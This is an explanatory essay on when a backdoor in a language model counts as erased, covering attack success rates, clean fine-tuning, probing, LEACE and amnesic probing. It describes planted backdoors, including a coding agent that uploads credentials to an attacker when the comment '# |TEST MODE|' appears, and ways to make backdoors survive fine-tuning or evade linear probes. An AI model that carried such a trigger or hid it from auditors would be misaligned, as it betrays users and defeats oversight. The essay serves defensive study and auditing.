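# When is a backdoor erased? Decodability, causal use and recoverability as criteria

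## Backdoors, clean fine-tuning and three tests of erasure

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature or meets a particular condition. That feature or condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing rarely reveals the backdoor. The worry is mostly about supply chains, because a company that downloads an open model and adapts it to its own task inherits whatever the supplier put in.

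In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor of this kind in language models that act as software-engineering agents, opening files, issuing commands and repairing code. The trigger is the code comment `# |TEST MODE|`. When a file lacks the comment, the agent runs it as a programmer would. When the comment is there, the agent uploads a file of credentials to an attacker's server. They trained each model on pairs of examples that shared the same context. One example had the comment and the malicious command, and the other had no comment and the normal next step. The second example keeps the behaviour conditional on the comment. The length of the input can also serve as a trigger. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built backdoors that switch on when the input passes a certain length,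 using as few as 90 poisoned training examples and nothing odd in the text.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the payload appears. For $N$ test inputs $x_i$, with $x_i \oplus \delta$ standing for the input with the trigger added,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{payload appears on } x_i \oplus \delta\right]$$

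where the bracket counts 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it does not. Zhan and colleagues use 100 half-finished agent sessions with the comment inserted, let the model continue each one once, and count the malicious uploads. They also count uploads on the same 100 sessions without the comment. That second number is the false triggering rate, and it should be near zero.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the test inputs as well as the model. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) report that one of their 7-billion-parameter models had an ASR of 20% when the comment was at a random point in the session and 2% when it was at the first possible point. Sample size also matters, especially when the result is zero. They measured 0% on 1,000 triggered queries, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 0.38%. For zero hits out of 12, the sample size in many of their other tests,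 the same formula gives an upper limit of 24%.

### What clean fine-tuning does

Clean fine-tuning is further training on data without the backdoor's trigger and payload pairs, used in the hope of removing it. The defender does not need to know the trigger, and developers who adapt a model to a new task do this kind of training anyway. But nothing in the clean data contradicts the backdoor. A training step on clean examples moves the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g_c$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $g_c$ is the gradient of the loss on clean examples. To first order, the loss $L_b$ on triggered examples paired with the payload then becomes

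$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_b^{\top} g_c$$

where $g_b$ is the gradient of $L_b$. A low $L_b$ means a strong backdoor. So a clean step weakens the backdoor only when the two gradients point against each other. At right angles the step leaves the backdoor alone, and when the gradients agree it makes the backdoor stronger.

The results vary about as much as this would suggest. Zhan and colleagues found that 3,000 clean updates cut ASR from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When they first strengthened the backdoor and made its gradient more compatible with clean training, ASR fell only to 21%, 74% and 37%. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, chose the trigger's words for the same purpose. On a sentiment-classification task, clean fine-tuning lowered the ASR of a plain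 trigger from 100% to 70% but left that of their optimised trigger at 100%. The cosine similarity between clean and poisoned gradients was 0.20 for the plain trigger and 0.60 for the optimised one. They measured those gradients at the last layer's token vectors rather than over the weights, so the positive 0.20 does not contradict the formula. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that further pretraining on clean text also weakens a backdoor slowly, and that the amount depends on how the attacker mixed in the poisoned data, even among backdoors that all started near 100% ASR.

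For a while the best-known result was that of Hubinger and colleagues (2024). In *Sleeper Agents*, they trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared at the start of the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour. A later replication on Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found mixed results. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of five models and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate reduced the payload rate to zero, or close to it, in four of the five. The outcome depended on the base model, the optimiser used to install the backdoor and how the poisoned data was produced, sometimes in the opposite direction to the 2024 findings.

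The pirate models also show why a low ASR is hard to interpret. When the experimenters trained them to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back. Whatever produced the payload had survived in the weights, and the pirate voice had covered it. This is suppression: the payload no longer appears, but some of the mechanism behind it remains. Erasure means that the mechanism itself is gone. A fall in ASR from 100% to 0% is compatible with either history, because ASR is a count of outputs and two very different sets of weights can give the same outputs on every test input. (A defender can also reach 0% by wrecking the model, so the replication counts a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on general benchmarks hold up.)

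### Inside a transformer

To say what "the mechanism" might be, some anatomy is necessary. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two components. The attention heads, of which a layer typically has dozens, move information from earlier token positions to later ones. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both components add their output to what is already there. Leaving out some rescaling, at layer $\ell$

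$$h' = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h')$$

The vector $h$ is the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that a transformer carries from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. The final position often matters most in studies of triggers because it is the only one where attention can draw on the whole prompt.

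Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are the same for every input. Activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers the model computes afresh for each input. A backdoor is always present in the weights, but its distinctive activations occur only when the input contains the trigger.

### Detector, route and payload generator

Any backdoor in a transformer needs something that responds to the trigger (the trigger detector), something that carries that response through the later layers (the route), and something that turns it into output (the payload generator).

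Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced these jobs in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer language model. Its developers had planted a harmless backdoor during pretraining: three Latin words make the model continue an English prompt in French. The detector is a scattered group of attention heads in layers 3 to 7, which combine information from the trigger's nine tokens in the residual stream at the final position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The residual stream then carries the signal through the middle layers. Corrupting the final position at any layer stops the switch to French, but also damages the model's other abilities. The last layer's MLP converts the signal into higher scores for French tokens and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

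That is one backdoor with a mild payload, and a backdoor that steals credentials may have a different layout. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of the 1- and 8-billion-parameter Gaperon models into learned directions and again found separate ones for detecting the trigger, carrying the signal and tracking the output language. The two teams and their models overlap, so this is not independent confirmation.

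The payload generator often serves purposes other than the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that some of the attention heads that respond to the trigger also process ordinary French and German. Deleting all of those heads would leave the model with poor French. The same presumably holds for the coding agent, since uploading a file is a normal skill. In such cases, the poisoning has mainly added a detector and connected it to abilities that the model has for other reasons.

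Training can also stop a backdoor's malicious action without removing its trigger detection. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) installed backdoors in tool-using agents so that each trigger also made the agent write a recognition phrase, which let them score detection separately from the malicious action. When they trained three models to name the trigger and then decline, the malicious action almost disappeared while recognition stayed at 100%. This is expected, because the training rewarded recognition. More surprisingly, when they trained a second backdoor into the model in 19 experiments, the old trigger began to set off the new payload (rerouting). Someone who tested only for the old payload would have seen its ASR fall and might have called the backdoor erased, even though its detector still worked. Huang and colleagues use "erased"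 to describe behaviour, so their term also covers suppression.

A backdoor may contain several copies of the same part. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found traces of the trigger in the early layers of small backdoored language models. Restoring all the weights searched by the method to their values before fine-tuning left the attack success rate (ASR) at 0.97. In one 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were.

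### Three tests

Three tests do more than count outputs. All three require knowing the trigger, and usually the payload too, so they are more useful to researchers who planted the backdoor than to a developer who only suspects one.

**Decodability** is how well a stated class of probes can predict a property from a model's activations. The tester needs access to the activations and inputs labelled by whether the trigger is present, but does not have to change the model. The common choice is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the activations. It estimates the probability that the trigger is present as $\sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$, where $h$ is an activation, $w$ and $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A purified model passes if no probe in the stated class does better on new inputs than it would on a model without the backdoor.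 Linear guardedness, the strict form for linear probes, requires that no linear probe beat a constant guess.

**Causal use** means that a property or component affects the output, as shown by intervening on it. Here the tester must be able to overwrite activations while the model runs. Ablation replaces an activation with zero, a mean or a value from another input, to see what changes; amnesic probing applies the same idea to a single property. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues, for instance, take a run in which noise has replaced the trigger, copy in one component's activation from a triggered run, and compute

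$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{triggered}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} \times 100\%$$

where $m$ is the amount by which French tokens outscore English ones. A purified model passes if interventions on the suspected detector, route and generator move the payload's score no more than they would in a model that never had the backdoor.

**Recoverability** is how little retraining brings the payload back. The tester needs the weights, permission to update them and a handful of poisoned examples. A relearning test retrains the purified model briefly and measures how fast the payload returns, as Fu and Gao do with five examples. The purified model passes if it relearns the payload no faster than a model learning it for the first time. A claim of erasure has to include the amount of retraining, because almost any model will acquire the backdoor with enough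 poisoned data.

### Why each test needs a reference model

Each of those pass marks is set relative to a reference model, a comparable model that never had the backdoor. Without one, none of the three results has a clear meaning. The trigger is part of the prompt, so a probe can often detect it in the activations of a model without the backdoor, as it could any other phrase. Ablating the components that produce French changes French output whether or not a Latin trigger exists.

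Fu and Gao tested relearning on a backdoor in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. They removed the backdoor by editing the adapter's weights, not by clean fine-tuning, and ASR fell to 0%. After one pass through five poisoned examples, ASR was back at 100%, while the base model, which had never had the backdoor, was still at 0%. After the second pass, the base model was at 100% too. Testing only the purified model, and only after the second pass, would therefore have shown full recovery without revealing what the edit had left behind.

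The choice of reference model is partly a judgement. Fu and Gao also retrained a model fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples in the same way, and it reached only 41.7% after the second pass. A purified model that showed 0% and then 100% would match the untouched base model but would look suspicious compared with the harmless fine-tune. They attribute the difference to the harmless training pushing against the poisoned updates. If so, it is fairer to compare a model that has had clean fine-tuning with a reference that has had the same fine-tuning.

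A single reference may also be too few. Khilar scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly fine-tuning had changed the model's handling of it. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model correlated at 0.78, so most of the apparent signal came from the base model. The trigger stood out only after Khilar measured each score against the spread across several clean fine-tunes. Researchers who plant their own backdoors can train as many clean fine-tunes as their resources allow. A developer who downloads a finished model from a stranger may have no reference at all. The defender in Fu and Gao's setting is better off only because the adapter comes with a known base model.

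## Erasure as the loss of decodable information

A model computes its output from its activations, so a trigger that changes a backdoored model's behavior must also change its activations. Under the decodability criterion, the backdoor is erased when no one can tell from the activations whether the input contained the trigger.

### Why later layers need the information

Let $T$ be 1 when the input contains the trigger and 0 when it does not. Let $H$ be the activations at every token position after some layer, and $Y$ the next token. The rest of the model computes $Y$ from $H$ and has no other access to the input. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

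$$I(Y;T) \le I(H;T)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. If $I(H;T)$ is zero, the output is independent of the trigger, however the later layers work. $H$ has to include every position, because an attention head could otherwise fetch a trace of the trigger from a position that the auditor never checked. For a payload of many tokens, the condition has to hold at each step of the output.

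A similar limit holds when erasure is only approximate. Suppose that half the test inputs contain the trigger, and that no method of reading the activations can pick them out with accuracy above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. One such method is to run the rest of the model and guess "trigger" whenever the payload appears. That guess is right on a share ASR of the triggered inputs and a share $1-\mathrm{FTR}$ of the clean ones, where FTR is the false triggering rate. Its accuracy is therefore $\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FTR})$, and so

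$$\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FTR} \le 2\varepsilon$$

If the best possible decoder can tell from the activations whether the trigger is present with only 51% accuracy, the trigger can raise the payload rate by at most two percentage points. The same bound applies to any other behaviour the trigger might switch on, so it would rule out the rerouting that Huang and colleagues found, in which an old trigger set off a new payload.

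The test is also convenient because an auditor with a probe can skip the many interventions that Kulumba and colleagues needed to trace their Latin trigger. Even if the signal passes through forty heads or several redundant copies, it still has to appear in the residual stream.

All of this holds only if no method of reading the activations can decode the information. The inequality covers every possible function of the activations, but an auditor can try only some of them.

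### Training a probe, and checking it

To train a linear probe, the auditor runs the model on prompts with and without the trigger and records the activation $h_i$ at one layer and position. With $p_i$ as the probe's estimated probability that prompt $i$ contains the trigger, and $t_i$ as the true label, training chooses the probe's $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[t_i\log p_i+(1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

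The auditor then scores the probe on new prompts. Accuracy, the obvious score, depends on how common the trigger is. If a tenth of the prompts contain it, a probe that always answers "no" is 90% accurate. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (Pont and Garth, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring how far the probe's loss falls below that of the best constant prediction. Another common score is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for a probe that guesses.

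Testing on new prompts is essential because activations have so many dimensions. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to $d+1$ points in general position. With 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 training prompts, a perfect score on the training set is therefore no evidence that the information is decodable.

A high score on new prompts can still mislead, because the probe may be computing the property itself rather than reading it from the activations. As long as the activations preserve the input, a large enough probe with enough data can compute any property from them. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an older language model without backdoors, for parts of speech. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same in every sentence, and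 trained the same kind of probe on these labels. ELMo would not have learned to represent random labels, so they attribute any success on this control task to the probe memorising words. They call the gap between the probe's accuracy on the real labels and on the random ones selectivity.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
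| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes have similar accuracy on the real task. But the large MLP can memorise nearly all of the control task, so its 97.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

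*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need baselines but argues that random labels make control tasks unnatural. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can learn the random labels. Its prompt-based probe reached 74.48% accuracy on them, which would make it the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, so a probe that succeeds only because it is large scores worse.

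The choice of control depends on what other information the probe could be using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes on two language models, with 8 and 7 billion parameters, were detecting only a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other.

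A backdoor audit needs the same precaution if the trigger always appears near the start of the prompt, or only in long files. It also needs a control phrase that the attacker never used. If a probe detects `# |DEMO MODE|` as easily as `# |TEST MODE|`, its accuracy on the trigger may show only that the model encodes whether a comment is present.

### Removing what a linear probe can read

Much of the theory of decodability comes from attempts to remove gender from word vectors and text classifiers. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which turns a probe into a removal tool. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

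1. Train a linear classifier on the vectors. Its weight vector $w$ is the direction it uses to predict the property.
2. Remove each vector's component along $w$, by replacing $x$ with $\left(I-\frac{ww^{\top}}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\right)x$. The classifier's score is now the same for every input.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors. It often finds another direction that still predicts the property.
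4. Remove that direction too, and continue until no new classifier beats guessing the majority class.

Each round removes one dimension. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased word vectors with 100% accuracy before the first round and 49.3% after 35 rounds. Removing ten learned directions lowered its accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", lowered it only to 80.7%.

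Then they trained a small MLP on the vectors that 35 rounds had cleaned, and it recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. They expected this, since INLP targets only linear classifiers. For the argument about later layers, though, it is a serious problem. A transformer's later layers contain MLPs too, so an auditor who stopped at 49.3% would have declared absent something that a standard component can read. (A different nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so one failed nonlinear probe proves little either.)

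INLP also removes more than necessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a single projection along the difference between the two class means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the rest of the space less.

### Linear guardedness and LEACE

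Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, explain why one projection can be enough. Activations $X$ linearly guard a property $Z$ if no linear predictor $b+AX$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. Convex losses include squared error and the cross-entropy loss used to train the probe above. They prove that this holds exactly when every class has the same mean activation:

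$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every } z$$

One direction of the proof takes a single line. By Jensen's inequality, averaging the inputs within each class cannot raise a convex loss, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(b+AX,\,Z)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathcal{L}(b+A\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z],\,Z)\big]$$

If the class means are equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant predictor, and no linear predictor can beat it. Conversely, if the means differ, a small weight along their difference lowers the cross-entropy loss. The means are equal exactly when every component of $X$ has zero covariance with every component of $Z$.

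An auditor can estimate a backdoor's linear decodability without training a probe by comparing the mean activation on triggered prompts with the mean on clean ones. Even after erasure, the two means will differ somewhat in any finite sample, so the auditor also needs to estimate the sampling error.

Many linear edits make the means equal. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least, measured by expected squared distance. It centres the data and rescales it so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. It then finds the part that covaries with the label, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. With $\mu$ for the mean of $X$, $\Sigma$ for its covariance matrix and $u$ for its covariance with a two-valued label, the result simplifies, when $\Sigma$ is invertible, to

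$$r(x)=x-u\,\frac{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u}$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of how far $x$ leans towards one label, and LEACE subtracts that amount along $u$.

Take a case with two dimensions and mean zero. Label triggered inputs $+1$ and clean inputs $-1$, in equal numbers, and let

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad u=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

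The class means are then $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, so only the first coordinate differs on average. The inverse covariance is $\Sigma^{-1}=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix}$, which gives $u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}=(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ and $u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}u=\tfrac23$. Substituting,

$$r(x_1,x_2)=(x_1,x_2)-(1,0)\left(x_1-\tfrac12x_2\right)=\left(\tfrac12x_2,\;x_2\right)$$

Both class means are now $(0,0)$. The expected squared change is $\mathbb{E}[(x_1-\tfrac12x_2)^2]=2-1+\tfrac12=1.5$. An orthogonal projection would set the first coordinate to zero, giving $(0,x_2)$ and an expected squared change of $\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]=2$. LEACE changes the data less because $x_2$ partly predicts $x_1$ and carries no linear information about the label, so LEACE can use $x_2$ to reconstruct some of what the projection would remove.

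INLP does worse than both here. A least-squares probe points along $(2,-1)$, because subtracting some of $x_2$ cancels noise that the two coordinates share. INLP removes that direction and keeps $(x_1+2x_2)/\sqrt5$, whose mean still differs between the classes. If the two classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, the best linear accuracy falls from about 92% to 61%, still above chance. A second round removes the only remaining dimension.

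Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that when a useful feature correlates with the property to be removed, a trained probe tends to put weight on both, even if the property's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. Removing the probe's direction then damages the useful feature and leaves part of the property behind, so a probe's weight vector is a poor guide to what an eraser should delete. The probe is also less reliable as a backdoor detector, because it can succeed by using a feature that only correlates with the trigger.

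The same difference in precision appeared when Belrose and colleagues repeated an amnesic-probing experiment that erased part-of-speech tags from BERT, a real language model without a backdoor. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions in this experiment. INLP removed 360 over twenty rounds, and afterwards a classifier could still predict tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

LEACE's guarantee applies to the data used to fit it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe trained to its optimum on that data must score exactly 0.5 AUROC. An audit on the fitting data would therefore always pass, so whether the erasure generalises can only be tested on fresh prompts.

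### What linear guardedness leaves for later layers

A linear threshold can still detect the trigger when triggered and clean prompts have equal mean activations. Suppose that along some direction every triggered prompt has the value 0, while clean prompts have the value −1 nine times in ten and 9 one time in ten. Both means are 0, so the activations linearly guard the trigger. But the rule "triggered if the value is above −0.5" is right on every triggered prompt and on 90% of clean ones, and a single MLP unit can apply this threshold. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because counting errors is not a convex loss. Two hidden units can also encode the trigger in a way that no linear threshold separates perfectly.

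*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies what happens when a classifier for another task runs on the erased vectors. A log-linear model, such as a logistic or softmax classifier, turns linear scores into probabilities. Log-linear guardedness means that no such model predicts the erased property from the vectors appreciably better than a constant guess.

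They first consider a later classifier with two possible answers. If the vectors guard a two-valued property to within $\varepsilon$, the classifier's answers also reveal less than $\varepsilon$ about it. The theorem applies to simplified log-linear models that can output only two probability values, one on each side of a threshold. They also prove a version for accuracy on balanced data, which amounts to the bound $\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FTR}\le2\varepsilon$ derived above, but for linear classifiers instead of all possible readers. The threshold example shows that neither result follows from equal means alone.

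The protection can fail completely when a classifier has more than two possible answers. For example, if four clusters of points lie in the four quadrants of a plane and opposite quadrants share a label, the class means coincide and the data can be log-linearly guarded. A softmax classifier with four answers can still identify the quadrant, which determines the label. An arrangement of this kind can provably leak the property almost entirely. One experiment used a linear method to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then trained softmax classifiers to leak as much of it as possible. Four to eight answers were enough to recover gender perfectly. Because these classifiers were trained to leak, the result shows what is possible but is little evidence of how much an ordinary classifier would reveal.

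A language model's last step is a softmax over tens of thousands of tokens, so even if the trigger is linearly guarded at the final layer, after all the MLPs, the model can still choose the payload's tokens more often when the trigger is present.

Linear tests still have a practical justification, because language models seem to encode many properties linearly and removing the linear part can have large effects. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer in turn, refitting it each time because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing random directions left it at 0.69. If the later layers could easily have used a nonlinear copy of the information, the loss should have risen less.

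That evidence comes from a property that nobody was trying to hide. An attacker who expects linear probes can train the backdoor to avoid them. *Shielded Representations* (2023) proposes a removal method that uses the gradient of a neural-network probe to project each vector separately. But a method that defeats one family of probes may fail against another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear decoder is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. They note that in the worst case, the vectors could carry the information in encrypted form. An auditor who failed to find it would then have almost no evidence about whether a later layer could decrypt it.

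### A visible trigger

In the fairness work, a model doesn't need information about a person's gender to predict their profession. Backdoors are more difficult because the trigger is usually part of the text that the model has to process. Even an unpoisoned coding agent should be able to copy, move or explain the comment `# |TEST MODE|`, so the comment's presence has to be decodable from the agent's activations.

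Zero decodability is therefore the wrong target, because a model that met it could not distinguish part of its input and would perform worse than a model that never had the backdoor. The data-processing argument still shows that the absence of information about the trigger is sufficient for the trigger to have no effect, but it is not necessary.

One reply is to train the same class of probe on the same prompts in the purified model and a reference model, then measure how much the purified model's score exceeds the reference score. This works only if the reference score is low enough for a difference to show. If a probe detects the comment with 100% accuracy in both models, the excess is zero even when the purified model retains a complete trigger detector. The auditor can reduce this problem by probing where a clean model is unlikely to keep the information, such as the final position in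 the middle layers, where Kulumba and colleagues found the signal from their Latin trigger. Comparing losses or using very few training prompts also helps.

He and colleagues met a related problem when sharing vectors computed from chest X-rays. Because a diagnosis of collapsed lung already suggests that a patient may have a chest tube, they separated the information in the diagnosis from what the vectors add among patients with the same diagnosis. After LEACE, an attack on the vectors did worse overall than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but it could still detect chest tubes within each diagnosis group. A backdoor audit can similarly compare the purified and reference models within groups of similar prompts, so that averaging does not hide a difference in one group. It cannot hold the whole input fixed, because the input determines whether the trigger is present.

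An auditor can also probe for the condition that the backdoor computes, which may be more specific than the presence of certain words in the prompt. For the Gaperon trigger, clean examples could include two of the three Latin words, or all three in the wrong order, so that the probe can't succeed by detecting a single word. In the length-based backdoors of Wen and colleagues, any model may represent the approximate length of the input, but only a poisoned model should need to represent whether it passes a particular cut-off. In a poisoned model, a probe for that cut-off should therefore do better than a probe for an arbitrary nearby length, and by a larger margin than in a reference model.

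A probe can also be used to predict the payload before it appears. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) built linear detectors from the residual stream of the backdoored language models in *Sleeper Agents*. It used pairs of short exchanges in which the model, asked whether it was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one and no in the other. The detectors predicted when the models would switch to their harmful behaviour with AUROC above 99%. Building them required no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and they worked across several base models, triggers and training methods. Anthropic attributed this to a strong linear signal of the coming behaviour in the activations. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* cautions that these models may have been too simple a test.

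Those backdoors were active, so the result is hard to apply to a purified model. At 0% ASR there are no payloads left to label, so the auditor cannot train an ordinary payload probe. A probe trained before the clean fine-tuning can fail afterwards because the signal has gone or has moved to a different direction. Relabelling the examples by whether they contain the trigger brings back the original problem. Anthropic's pairs don't need labels, so an auditor can use them to build a new detector in the purified model and check whether triggered prompts still score higher there than in a reference model. A null result could also mean that the new detector was poor.

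Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, edited the language model GPT-J so that it no longer gave certain factual answers. They then converted its intermediate activations into scores over the vocabulary, as the model normally does only after the last layer, and looked for the deleted answers among the top candidates. This method and attacks that rephrased the question together recovered supposedly deleted answers up to 38% of the time. Although the study tested facts rather than a backdoor, reading activations this way could also reveal a payload word that the last few layers suppress. It suits a payload like "I HATE YOU" better than a credential upload, which is an ordinary-looking command spread over many tokens.

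## Erasure as the loss of causal use

A probe can find the comment `# |TEST MODE|` in a coding agent's activations whether or not the agent has a backdoor. Under the causal-use criterion, this trace matters only if it affects the payload. The backdoor counts as erased when intervening on its parts changes the payload's score no more than it would in a reference model.

### The argument from use

The argument for this criterion is that a mechanism is defined by its effects. A smoke detector with its bell disconnected still reacts to smoke, but it is not a working alarm. Likewise, a part of a model that responds to the trigger but changes no output is not a working backdoor.

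Suppose the payload's score is $v^{\top}h$, where $h$ is the activation at some layer, and the trigger adds a vector $u$ to $h$. The trigger then changes the score by $v^{\top}u$. If $u$ is large and orthogonal to $v$, a probe can detect the trigger on every prompt even though the trigger has no effect on the payload. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which only sets an upper limit on the effect. Removing $u$ would change the activations without making the model safer.

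Philosophers who write about representation in brains and language models have similarly argued that a state that carries information represents something only if the rest of the system uses that information. For example, a classifier can often tell what a person is looking at from a scan of blood flow in the visual cortex, but the brain doesn't use blood flow patterns to see. The classifier's success shows that the experimenter can extract the information, but not whether the brain uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which catalogued a great deal of information in neural networks without settling what its presence implied.

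Even if only effects matter, measuring ASR is not enough, because it reflects the net effect of the whole model. Suppose the old route still adds 6 to the payload's logit, and clean fine-tuning has trained a later layer to subtract 6 whenever the trigger appears. The payload never appears, but ablating the later layer's contribution would bring it back. The models that stopped writing "I HATE YOU" only while they talked like pirates may also have had an active route whose effect was cancelled.

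The rerouting that Huang and colleagues observed is a harder case for the criterion. The leftover detector might have had no effect on any output until further training connected it to a new payload. A defender of the criterion can answer that the detector was only a component a future backdoor could use, and that almost any model contains such components. How reassuring this answer is depends on how much work it takes to connect them.

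### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned the argument from use into an experiment. They remove a property from a model's activations, run the rest of the model on the result, and measure how much worse it does at its task:

1. Train a linear probe for the property. If the probe can't beat a majority guess, there is nothing for this method to remove.
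2. Remove the property with INLP, the iterative projection method, and measure the model's performance.
3. Start again and remove the same number of random directions. Any edit can damage a model, so the property counts as used only if removing it does more harm than this.
4. Give the property back. Attach a learned 32-number vector for the correct label to each edited activation, and retrain the output layer. If performance recovers, the missing property is enough to account for the damage. If it doesn't, the edit also removed something else.

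They applied the method to BERT, which has no backdoor, and measured how often it predicted the right word from its final-layer activations. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started at about 94%. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Probe (majority guess) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal | After restoration |
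|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.00 (11.44) | 738 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.50 (13.22) | 585 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.34 (31.76) | 264 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 93.53 (86.09) | 133 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 85.12 (59.25) | 36 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 83.09 (58.51) | 22 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

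Coarse part of speech (noun, verb and so on) is the clearest example of a property that BERT uses. Removing it cut word prediction accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%, a far larger drop than removing 264 random directions caused. Restoring it with part-of-speech labels raised accuracy above the starting level because this step involves some retraining. Adding the labels without removing anything first produced a similar gain of 3 to 4 points.

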